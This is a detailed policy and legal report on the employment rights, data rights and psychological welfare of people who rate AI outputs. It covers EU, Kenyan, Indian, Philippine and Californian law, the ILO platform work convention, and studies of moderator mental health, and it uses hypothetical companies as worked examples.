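Each member state keeps its own definition of employment, and courts have reached opposite results on similar work. In 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who checked product displays in shops and petrol stations for a crowdwork app was an employee. He could refuse any task, but the app gave people who completed many tasks better access to work, so he had to keep accepting them to earn a reasonable hourly income. In 2022, France's highest court overturned a judgment that people doing similar checks for the app Click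 and Walk were employees. They could abandon a task, and the court found that the company had no power to give them orders or punish them.

Even without the directive, Juniper's German raters could use the German ruling to argue that they are employees, especially if Quillwork offers more tasks to people who rarely refuse them. But they work about 80 hours over twelve weeks, or under seven hours a week, while the man in the German case worked about 20 hours a week. Short hours don't rule out employment, but they make it harder to argue that the system kept the raters tied to the app.

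The presumption covers only the period from December 2, 2026 onward, even if the contract is older. It also doesn't apply to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a member state chooses to extend it. A rater could therefore win paid leave in a labor court and still have to argue separately for pension contributions.

### Data that platforms' software may not use

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations. Platforms also may not use these systems to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They may not use them to infer someone's ethnicity, migration status, politics, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation, or to predict whether the person will join a union or strike. These bans apply from the start of recruitment, so a platform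 may not use an AI interviewer to score an applicant's voice for anxiety.

Screenshots of a rater's own computer are hard to reconcile with these rules. Scale AI acknowledges in its terms that its screen monitoring can capture notifications and private content. A screenshot that includes a message from the rater's sister contains data about a private conversation, and Article 7 has no exception for data captured by accident.

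Quillwork may compare a rater's selfie with an earlier one of the same person if the GDPR allows it, but it may not identify someone by searching a database of many people's faces. This probably rules out searching all raters' faces for one person who runs 40 accounts, which would be an effective way to catch account sellers. Quillwork can still look for shared bank accounts or devices.

The preamble also states that platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their data, because that consent may not be freely given. Preambles don't bind companies by themselves, and this passage is about automated monitoring and management. So Juniper's plan to ask for consent to compare age bands or publish choices isn't clearly unlawful. But Quillwork should keep those answers away from any software that assigns or checks work.

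### A personality questionnaire that assigns tasks

If a vendor gives raters in Italy a personality test, and its software sends tasks about violence to people with low anxiety scores, the software is using data about their psychological state. Article 7 prohibits this even if the vendor means well.

The vendor could reply that the test measures stable traits, while the law mentions only a "state", which might mean something temporary. That argument is weak for anxiety, since many tests include questions about how often someone feels tense or afraid. It is stronger for conscientiousness. A questionnaire that screens for autism or attention deficit disorder would also fall under the ban on inferring health or disability.

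Whether Article 7 applies depends on how the vendor uses the answers. If researchers study the answers separately and the answers never affect anyone's work, Article 7 probably doesn't apply, though the GDPR does. If a coordinator reads the scores and the software then uses the coordinator's categories to assign tasks, the vendor is still using an automated system to support decisions about workers.

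A simpler approach is to ask raters whether they are willing to take violent tasks and let them change their answer at any time. The vendor doesn't need to know their reasons. This approach also avoids the risk of breaking Article 7, which can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Suspensions and refused pay

By a rater's first working day, the platform must explain in writing what its systems monitor, who receives the data and which factors most influence automated decisions. It must also give the grounds on which it can suspend an account or refuse pay.

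A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The preamble defines a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including their access to tasks. Withholding tasks from a rater because of a quality score could therefore count as a restriction, even if the rater can still log in.

When an automated system has supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The same duty applies when the platform refuses to pay for work. The rater can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the rater's rights, the platform must correct it or offer compensation.

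Mistaken deactivations seem to be common on other kinds of platforms. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of them were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey doesn't measure errors on rating platforms, but it is a good reason to let raters respond before they lose an account.

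Many of these rights also belong to genuine contractors:

| Protection | Employees | Genuine contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on emotional data, private conversations, inferred traits and face searches | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision on suspension | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasons and a review within two weeks | Yes | Yes, with an exception for "business users" |
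| Private channel for contacting other workers | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against retaliation for using these rights | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment of the software's health risks | Yes | No |
| Consultation before major software changes | Yes | No |
| Minimum wage and paid leave under national law | Yes | Usually no |

The exception is unlikely to affect raters. "Business users" are people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online platform, while raters work for vendors and labs.

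### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on reporting by EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

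A rater generally can't enforce a directive against a private company before the member state turns it into national law. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and in some cases the rater can claim damages from the state.

The European Commission can also take governments to court for missing a directive's deadline. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for missing a deadline under a directive on whistleblowers. Such fines put pressure on governments but don't compensate workers. For now, the Commission has urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

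### An Outlier-type platform in France

France was still drafting its law in December, so French law still presumes that a rater in Lyon who registered as self-employed is not an employee. To overturn that presumption, she has to prove that the platform gives her orders, checks whether she follows them and can punish her if she doesn't.

The Click and Walk ruling helps the platform, but a rater can argue that her case is different if she works under a timer and the platform suspends people for poor ratings. She can also cite a 2020 decision in which the same court found an Uber driver to be an employee. Like most raters, he couldn't set his own prices or build up his own customers.

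A rater in Milan, using the same website, is already protected by a national law based on the directive. Until France passes one, the rater in Lyon must rely mainly on the GDPR, which restricts decisions made entirely by software. Breaking the GDPR can still be expensive for a platform. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A platform with raters in both cities would be wise to use the Italian standard in France now, since it will have to change its French procedures anyway.

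### A Kenyan firm with a European client

Suppose a company in Berlin buys ratings from an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. The Platform Work Directive doesn't protect the firm's workers, because they work outside the EU. If the Berlin company decides which personal data to collect about them, the GDPR probably applies to that company. Kenyan law governs the workers' pay, contracts and dismissals.

Kenyan courts have allowed outsourced workers to sue the client too. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and his employer, Sama, alleging forced labor and union-busting. In February 2023 Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the case.

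The next month, other moderators sued after Sama decided to close its moderation business and lay them off. The group eventually grew to about 185 people. They alleged that the layoffs were unlawful and that Meta had told its next vendor, Majorel, not to hire them.

In an interim ruling in June 2023, the judge found that Meta appeared to be the moderators' main employer and Sama its agent. Meta provided the work and the technology, and set standards for performance and accuracy. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that it couldn't be sued in Kenya. These decisions let the cases go forward but didn't establish that Meta had broken the law.

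Although the plaintiffs were moderators, the reasoning could extend to raters. If Larkfield writes the guidelines, supplies the rating software and sets accuracy targets for the 600 people in Nairobi, it has similar control over their work. Their three-month contracts don't remove the risk. Under Kenyan case law, an employer can normally let a fixed-term contract expire, but a worker may have a claim if the employer gave them good reason to expect renewal.

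Kenyan workers and politicians have sought opposite changes to outsourcing law. In July 2023, workers at Sama who had labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI asked parliament to investigate their treatment and regulate harmful outsourced technology work. A 2024 Senate bill, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, would instead have made the outsourcing firm, not its client, responsible for claims by the firm's staff.

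President William Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that the law had already changed and nobody would take the companies to court again, but the bill was still before the Senate. Larkfield should check the bill's status before signing a contract. If it became law, Nairobi raters might be able to bring claims only against a vendor that has little money left once its main client leaves.

### India and the Philippines

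India's Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, recognizes platform workers as a group separate from employees. Platforms must pay 1–2% of their annual turnover into a social security fund, capped at 5% of what they pay those workers. The code's list of covered businesses is broad enough that it probably includes rating platforms. But the code doesn't give contractors a minimum wage or make them employees.

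Staff of Indian outsourcing firms have stronger rights, including a minimum wage. If a contractor fails to pay its workers, Indian law can require the contractor's client to pay them instead. This helps most when the client has operations in India, because a rater in Hyderabad would find it much harder to collect from a lab that has only a contract with an Indian vendor.

In the Philippines, courts ask who selects, pays and can dismiss the worker, and especially who controls how the work is done. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that delivery riders for the online store Lazada were employees, although their contracts called them independent contractors. Quillwork's 400 Filipino raters could similarly argue that they are employees, because Quillwork assigns their tasks, sets the price and decides which answers to accept.

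Philippine law often makes a client liable for wages that its contractor fails to pay. In 2017, however, the labor department announced that its main order on contracting did not apply to business process outsourcing. A rater employed by an outsourcing firm therefore has a clearer claim against that firm than against its client.

### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. On June 12, 2026, it voted 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, to adopt the first global treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) reports that the United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty and the UK abstained. It also confirms that the treaty covers data labeling.

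The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), also called Convention 193, would require countries that ratify it to:

- classify workers mainly by the facts of how they work and are paid;
- protect all platform workers' health and their right to organize;
- make platforms pay on time and in full, with at least any applicable minimum wage for employees;
- make platforms tell workers about automated systems before they start;
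- provide written explanations of harmful automated decisions, and reviews of suspensions and withheld pay, on request;
- let workers see, correct and delete their personal data, subject to rules on keeping records.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the treaty matters because of the combined effect of its provisions, and sees its coverage of self-employed people as central to that effect. De Stefano also reads the right to leave a dangerous situation as covering online workers exposed to harmful content. That right could matter to people who rate violent content, but the treaty requires an "imminent and serious danger" to life or health, and a vendor would probably dispute whether one disturbing text met that standard. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so employers may interpret the right more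 narrowly.

The convention is weaker than the EU directive in several ways. It has no presumption of employment and no specific ban on using emotional data. Countries need only consider whether to extend minimum pay to contractors. They can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if covering them would cause substantial problems, which could leave out some raters.

The ILO's Convention 193 on platform work is not yet in force. It takes effect twelve months after two countries register their ratifications, so it could not have taken effect before June 2027, even if two had ratified it on the day of the vote. Brazil's government sent it to Congress in November, where it needs 60% of the votes in both houses (Lemos and Carvalho, 2026, *Governo envia ao Congresso proposta de ratificação da Convenção 193 da OIT*). A Philippine labor group has also called for ratification (Ecaldre,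 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*). The employer-side law firm Littler expects dozens of countries to join, but not the United States (*ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*).

Kenya's ratification matters more for Juniper's Nairobi office than the United States' does. Even if Kenya ratifies the treaty, Quillwork could argue that its office is an ordinary outsourcing business and not a platform. The treaty's definition of a platform requires automated decision-making, so a lot would depend on whether software or supervisors assign the work.

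### Supply-chain due diligence

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for serious human rights problems in their own operations and supply chains, and to prevent or end them. Ratings are an input to an AI model, so a vendor that supplies them should fall within the supply chain of any lab the directive covers.

In early 2026 the EU cut the number of companies the law covers. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and to non-EU companies with over €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, regardless of how many people they employ. Google, Microsoft and Meta are large enough to be covered, but a smaller lab such as Larkfield is not. The Berlin company in the earlier example is not covered either, unless it is very large.

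Companies don't have to comply until July 2029. The changes also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so a rater in Nairobi who wants compensation will have to find a basis in national law. Regulators can still fine companies, and a covered lab can't ignore credible evidence that a vendor breaks up unions or withholds wages.

Some vendors may be large enough for the law to apply to them directly. Teleperformance, a French outsourcing group with hundreds of thousands of employees, bought Majorel in 2023. A 2017 French law already requires very large French companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses, including at their subsidiaries abroad. Workers at such a vendor may therefore be able to bring claims in French courts even when the vendor's client is in California.

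### Objections about cost, relocation and gaps

Companies' objection about cost has some substance. When the European Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in 2021, it estimated that platforms of all kinds might face up to €4.5 billion a year in extra costs. For Juniper, the German bill at the minimum wage is €278,000. If those 250 people became employees, four weeks of paid leave a year would add about 8%, and employers' charges on small part-time jobs could add roughly 30% to that:

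€278,000 × 1.083 × 1.30 ≈ €391,000

That is an increase of about 41%, not including the cost of running the payroll. However, Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Commission estimate that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions under current arrangements.

Online work is also easier to relocate than food delivery. A vendor could move English-language comparison work from Lisbon to Manila by the next morning. After the Kenyan lawsuits, contractors moderated Facebook content in Ghana, where workers also began preparing legal claims. But companies also leave countries without new labor laws, as Scale AI's platform Remotasks did when it abruptly stopped operating in Kenya in 2024. Some work has to stay where it is. Larkfield, for example, can't learn what German raters prefer by hiring people in Manila.

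Employers' representatives at the ILO asked for more flexible rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Worker groups think their own side gave up too much. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* calls the treaty's protections groundbreaking but argues that labor groups had to weaken or drop important demands. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and other parts of the solidarity economy, objects that negotiators ran out of time to finish a recommendation with detailed guidance. Without that guidance, governments have more room to interpret phrases such as "appropriate measures" in platforms' favor.

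European unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labor law when they carry out the directive, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The directive forbids governments from using it as grounds to reduce protection, but a worker may need years in court to enforce that rule.

Without waiting for any of these laws, Larkfield could require Quillwork to give all 1,500 raters an explanation of its automated systems, a human decision before suspension and a written answer to appeals within two weeks. It could also promise to pay wages that Quillwork fails to pay. These terms would cost much less than making every rater an employee, and they would still apply if work moved from Germany to the Philippines.

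## Limiting psychological harm from the work

About one in twenty of Juniper's pairs deals with suicide, abuse or violence, so the average rater will read 40 of them. At six minutes each, that is four hours over twelve weeks. Most of the medical evidence is about content moderators, who may see distressing material for three hours a day. Juniper's average rater is probably at much lower risk, but a vendor can give most of the disturbing work to a few people, and some rating tasks are more distressing than reading.

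### Tasks that can harm

Labeling violent images can mean looking at them longer and more closely than a moderator would. Workers annotate thousands of crime scene photographs to teach an AI system to write autopsy reports. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler, told AFP (2025) that labelers have to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them, and that they got no mental health support. Raters can also come across illegal material. Some workers at xAI told Business Insider that they had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

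Other raters have to write the harmful text themselves. In red-teaming, a tester repeatedly tries to make a model misbehave and records the results. For example, the tester might write as a white supremacist would to see whether the model produces racist propaganda. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing the attacker carries risks that viewing harmful content doesn't, such as guilt and shame. They cite interviews in which people felt worse about themselves the better they got at playing the attacker, and a virtual reality experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. Participants in the experiment showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though the effect was weaker. This is evidence of short-term stress rather than lasting illness, and red-teamers in a study by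 Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

In January 2025, six people who had worked on Outlier sued Scale AI, alleging that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without proper psychological support. Scale AI said it warns people about sensitive content and lets them opt out.

Playing a role for long periods is a third risk. After each shift annotating pornography, Michael Geoffrey Asia worked a second job as the human behind AI sex bots, according to Koebler. An algorithm assigned the personas he used while sexting with people he suspected were lonely Americans. Pendse and colleagues describe professional actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas or confused the characters' thoughts with their own.

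### Time pressure, rejection and secrecy

Raters can also suffer when the content is harmless. GIZ reports accuracy targets of 98% to 99%, with bonuses that make up 50% to 70% of some workers' total pay. Such targets make little sense for subjective judgments, where two careful raters might agree on only 80% of pairs. Workers rarely learn how the software calculated their scores, so they can't tell whether a rejection was their fault or how to avoid the next one.

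Disturbing content makes the pressure on moderators worse. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) quotes a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region who had to make quick decisions about ambiguous posts on the war there. He said this affected reviewers' scores and bonuses.

Secrecy agreements can keep people from talking about their work, and are sometimes attached to contracts that never name it. GIZ found that the agreements discouraged workers from telling relatives or even therapists what they had seen.

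### What the health studies found

The most serious findings concern the Kenyan moderators who sued Meta and Sama. Psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or other conditions, according to Stockwell (2024) in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. Symptoms of PTSD include unwanted memories, avoidance and constant alertness after a traumatic experience. Under the American diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to disturbing images at work is a possible cause.

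These are clinical diagnoses, which are stronger evidence than questionnaire scores. But Kanyanya examined moderators who were suing, to provide evidence for their side, and had no comparison group. The diagnoses are good evidence that many of these moderators were ill, but not of how common such illness is among moderators in general.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America, who spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48.5% scored above the cutoff for depression.

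The researchers also interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 data labelers and technology support workers. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers found that only one currently had PTSD. Questionnaire rates are therefore a poor substitute for diagnoses. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with nobody in the comparison group. The paper describes moderators as eight times as likely to have one, but that ratio is based on only three cases.

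This comparison provides little evidence about raters who label violent text, because the labelers in it did not expect to see distressing content. The researchers also didn't test anyone before they started the job, so some of the differences may have existed already.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About 34% had scores associated with clinical depression, compared with 48% in an earlier, open online survey. The two groups differed in age and region, but part of the gap may be due to who chose to answer.

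Self-selection can easily distort a result this much. Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters have serious symptoms, and 30% of them answer a survey, compared with 10% of the others. The survey gets 60 replies from people with symptoms and 80 from people without, so the measured rate is 43% when the true rate is 20%. A survey can also underestimate the rate if the worst-affected people have already quit.

Evidence about raters themselves is thinner. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) reports PTSD and drug dependency from interviews with 113 moderators and data labelers in four countries. Such interviews can reveal kinds of harm but not how common they are. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers, and six in ten called their work mentally exhausting. Participation was voluntary, and even a random sample of 57 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.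 Exhaustion also isn't a diagnosis, and because the survey took place during mass layoffs, respondents' fear of losing their jobs may explain some of it.

The moderators' results apply less well to red-teamers, who may feel guilt that moderators don't, and to people who read disturbing text only occasionally. The 25.9% figure is not a reliable estimate for Juniper.

### What task designers tell raters

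For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork tasks with sensitive content, 16 from industry and seven from universities. All but one were in the United States. The designers mostly decided what to disclose by intuition. One assumed that crowdworkers were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works" and could tolerate most content, while another reviewed items with colleagues to agree on a limit.

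The designers' warnings varied just as much. Some listed only keywords such as "toxicity", or said there might be sensitive material. Others named hate speech or warned that the task could cause fear and depression. One told workers they could leave at any time without negative effects, but people who left early lost their pay.

Several designers worried that a clear warning would put people off or influence their answers. One needed people who would react strongly for a project, so they turned off a platform filter that admitted only workers who had agreed to sensitive tasks. Others thought warnings improved the data, and one noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly.

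Designers also had limited ways of finding out about harm. On one platform, people who left a task early never saw the feedback form, so those most upset by the task couldn't easily report it. One designer had stopped collecting feedback, believing that workers exaggerated. Another said a worker had blamed his PTSD on a task.

The interviews explain why warnings are inconsistent, but a sample of 23 can't show how often designers leave them out. People who volunteer to discuss workers' well-being may also be more careful than most.

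Members of a Stanford student project met separately with Scale AI and Turkopticon, a worker-run group for people on Mechanical Turk. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) reports that Turkopticon told them about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. Some workers felt unable to choose another project because this kind of work paid best.

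### Warnings and the right to skip

The main reason to warn raters about upsetting material is to let them refuse the task. A specific warning, given before they accept, names the subject, the format and the worst thing they are likely to see. It probably doesn't make the material less upsetting. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) pooled experiments on content warnings, mostly conducted outside workplaces, and found that warnings didn't reduce distress and made people slightly more anxious beforehand.

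Raters can refuse freely only if they don't lose pay, rating points or future tasks for it. None of these studies tested a penalty-free skip button by itself, so the argument for one is based on consent, not proven health benefits. When a rater skips a task, Quillwork could pay for the time already spent and immediately offer another batch at the same rate. It should prevent supervisors from seeing who skips what, because someone who avoids every question about rape may be revealing something about their past.

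Skipping can also bias the data. If survivors of abuse skip the pairs about abuse, Larkfield will collect fewer judgments from the people who know most about it. Larkfield should report how many raters in each country skipped each topic, and accept the resulting gap in the data.

### Exposure limits and filters

The evidence on limiting exposure is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored about the same as those who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and hours per day, but most of their participants spent four hours or less on such content, so the study could easily have missed one. Together, the studies give some reason to avoid daily exposure, though neither can prove that a limit prevents illness.

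Annotators for *STEMTOX* (2025) were given 50 memes a day to label and a 15-minute well-being session, but the paper's description of these measures includes no results on the annotators' health.

Juniper needs 60,000 judgments on sensitive pairs. The load on each rater depends on how many volunteer for them:

| Volunteers | Sensitive pairs per person | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 40 | 20 minutes |
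| 500 | 120 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 600 | 5 hours |

With 500 volunteers, Quillwork could set a limit of one hour on one day a week. If only 100 people volunteer, Larkfield should buy fewer of these judgments instead of raising the limit. The limit also has to cover work for other clients, because Juniper takes up only 80 hours of a Nairobi employee's twelve weeks and the same person may spend the rest labeling violence for someone else.

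In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring images lowered viewers' negative feelings by 26% on average but made the images much harder to interpret. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) discusses a study of grayscale and blurring that also found blurred images hard to use. A rater can start with a blurred image and reveal only the part needed. These filters don't help with Juniper, which uses text. Quillwork could instead hide each sensitive conversation behind a topic label until the rater opens it, but this is untested.

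### Supervisors and counseling

In both of Gauthier and colleagues' groups, moderators with a lower opinion of their workplace culture had more symptoms of depression. This may be because bad workplaces harm people, or because depressed people judge their workplaces more harshly. *When Testing AI Tests Us* also cites a survey in which talking to colleagues was associated with less distress. These findings make trained supervisors a sensible idea, but they don't show whether the training works. At a minimum, supervisors should be able to stop a session without asking for a diagnosis, and the break shouldn't count against the rater. GIZ found that in Indonesia, wellness breaks lowered productivity scores or had to be made up in unpaid overtime.

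Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers borrow two habits from actors. De-roling means deliberately stepping out of character, for example by using a separate computer profile for the attacks and closing it afterward. Debriefing means talking with others about how the role felt. Both require few resources, but the researchers propose them by analogy and don't test them on raters.

Counseling programs don't necessarily work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that moderators' employers always provide some mental health support, yet its interviewees described depression, tremors and suicide attempts. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used well-being services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) but no less general distress than those who didn't. Counseling could still be helping, because people who feel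 worse are more likely to seek it, which could hide its benefit.

The outsourcing company TaskUs followed 311 moderators in its own resilience program for 18 months. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant increase in secondary trauma. The abstract says that burnout declined, but in the paper's own data the average burnout score rose slightly, from 16.9 to 18.0 on a scale of 10 to 50, among the 131 people with results from all three surveys. All the researchers worked for TaskUs. The study had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without the program.

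The main argument for independent counselors is that workers may trust them more. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who worried about confidentiality had considerably more distress, and GIZ heard that workers avoided in-house counseling for fear of losing their jobs. Neither finding shows that independent counselors get better results. Larkfield should still pay an outside provider that reports only the total cost, and should state in the secrecy agreement that raters may tell a doctor or therapist anything.

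### Care after the contract ends

Symptoms can outlast a three-month contract. Kanyanya said in an affidavit, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that many of the Kenyan moderators were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped. This shows a need for care after the work ends, but not which kind works best for raters. Good evidence supports trauma-focused therapy for PTSD in general.

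Many raters can't pay for counseling themselves, and most of the American workers surveyed by the Communications Workers of America had no health insurance from their employer. *Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2025) recommends that companies buying data work share the cost of mental health support and that remedies include care after exposure. Larkfield could set aside money for twelve months of counseling before the project starts, so that the care doesn't depend on Quillwork keeping the contract or staying in business.

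### Replacing raters with AI

AI labelers can remove much of the routine exposure to harmful content. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of people to compare answers for harmfulness. The project still used more than 42,000 red-teaming prompts that people had written to provoke bad behavior.

If Larkfield let a model judge 80% of Juniper's 20,000 sensitive pairs and had three people check 5% of those, human judgments on sensitive pairs would fall from 60,000 to 14,400, a cut of 76%. But the remaining pairs would probably be the most ambiguous or extreme, so an hour of this work could become harder. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* describes a similar pattern in moderation, where people train the systems, review their errors and still have to identify the most disturbing content.

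Replacement also takes away paid work, and Larkfield can't use it to learn what its German or Kenyan raters prefer. It makes most sense for clear-cut cases. The exposure limits should stay in place for the people who handle the rest.

### Rewriting a task notice

Quillwork might advertise a batch of ten pairs like this:

> **Compare chatbot answers.** Read two answers and choose the better one. Some content may be sensitive.

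A rater could accept that expecting a few swear words. This version describes the same batch:

> **Compare chatbot answers about suicide and self-harm**
>
> **What you will read:** Ten text conversations, with no images. In most of them, someone says they want to die. Two describe a method, and one is about a 15-year-old. Some chatbot answers are cruel or encourage self-harm.
>
> **What you will do:** Choose the better answer and explain why in a sentence. You won't have to write harmful text or play a role.
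>
> **Time:** About an hour, with no timer. You won't get another batch like this for a week.
>
> **How it may affect you:** You may feel sad or anxious, sleep badly or have unwanted memories. This can happen even if similar material hasn't bothered you before.
>
> **Your choice:** You can take a different batch at the same pay. You can also skip a pair or stop at any time. We will pay you for the time you have spent and offer you other work. Your rating won't change, and you don't have to give a reason.
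>
> **Support:** You can speak to an independent counselor for free until twelve months after your last task. Larkfield and Quillwork won't know that you called. You may tell the counselor, or your own doctor, anything about this work.
>
> **[Choose this batch] [Give me a different batch]**

Quillwork should put the counselor's number and a local crisis line on every page of the task, since a rater may need them halfway through. It also has to fill in the warning's details from the actual batch, because raters would soon learn to ignore a standard warning that appeared on every task.

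The notice describes the subject without hinting at which answers are better, so it shouldn't bias the choices much. Larkfield can check by writing two accurate versions, one more detailed, giving each to a random half of the volunteers, and comparing their choices. If the wording makes a difference, Larkfield should publish it with the results and keep the warning.

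## Answering raters' requests for records and their complaints

A rater who falls ill after working on Juniper and wants compensation has to show how much violent text they read, but Quillwork, the vendor, holds the records that would prove it. A rater who loses pay over a quality score also needs records that Quillwork holds. European and Californian laws let people demand such records, but a vendor might ignore the request. Outlier, for example, allegedly ignored requests from four workers.

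### Rights over a rater's own records

Under Chapter III of the GDPR, *Rights of the data subject*, a rater can ask the controller for a copy of their personal data, and the first copy is free. The controller must also explain why it uses the data, how long it will keep them and who receives them. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people can normally demand the recipients' names, not just a category such as "clients". A rater who knows the buyer only as "the client" can therefore find out which lab bought the work.

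In a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam, the Court held that both the candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. A rater's judgments and a reviewer's notes on them are similar. The Court added that the right to correction doesn't let candidates fix wrong answers after the exam. So a rater can correct a record that lists the wrong first language but can't change a choice they now regret, because the record accurately shows what they chose.

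The right to erasure applies, for example, when someone withdraws consent or the controller no longer needs the data. It has many exceptions, and the controller can keep data it needs to comply with tax law or deal with a legal claim. A controller that corrects or erases data must normally tell everyone it sent the data to, so Quillwork would have to tell Larkfield about the change.

A rater in a dispute should ask for a copy of their data before asking for its erasure. They can also ask for "restriction", which makes the controller store the data but not otherwise use it. This can stop a vendor from acting on an accusation of cheating while it checks the facts, or preserve records the vendor was about to delete if the rater needs them for a legal claim. Quillwork deletes time records 90 days after the last payment, so a rater who wants to claim unpaid wages should ask before then.

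Data portability is the right to take data to another company in a machine-readable file. It covers only data the person provided, and only if the controller uses it on the basis of consent or a contract. Larkfield relies on legitimate interests for raters' judgments, so the right doesn't cover those. It doesn't cover a quality score either, because the vendor calculated it. The Platform Work Directive partly fills this gap by letting platform workers take their ratings and reviews with them, though it doesn't require other platforms to accept them.

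The controller has one month to respond. It can take two more months if the request is complex or there are many requests, but it must tell the rater why within the first month. It doesn't need anyone's permission to extend the deadline, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?* If a rater writes on March 3, Quillwork must reply or explain an extension by April 3. With the extension, it has until June 3 to reply.

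### Employees and contractors in California

California's privacy law gives similar rights to employees and contractors who live in the state, but it generally covers only businesses with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or data on at least 100,000 people or households. The state's labor code gives employees additional rights.

| | GDPR | California's privacy law | California's labor code |
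|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask? | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| What can they get? | A copy of their personal data | A copy of their personal data | Their personnel file and pay records |
| Can they correct or delete data? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, but deletion covers only data collected from them | No |
| How long can the company take? | One month, or three with an extension | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | 30 days for personnel files, 21 for pay records |

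Misclassification therefore makes it harder for raters to get the records that might show they are employees. If a vendor ignores a request, raters also can't sue under the privacy law, which allows private suits only over certain data breaches. They have to complain to state regulators instead.

From January 1, 2027, California will also require covered businesses to explain certain automated decisions on request. The rules apply to software that replaces, or nearly replaces, human judgment in decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal.

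### Five requests to two outsourcing firms

Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, tested access requests on two firms that sell content moderation and data work. Five members of the African Content Moderators Union were co-researchers and are named as authors. Three in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, and two in Nigeria wrote to Sama. All five had left these companies.

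The workers first listed the data they remembered the companies collecting. With help from the Swiss group PersonalData.IO, they asked whether the companies held data about them, then requested specific categories. They sent up to three follow-ups when a company withheld something. The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

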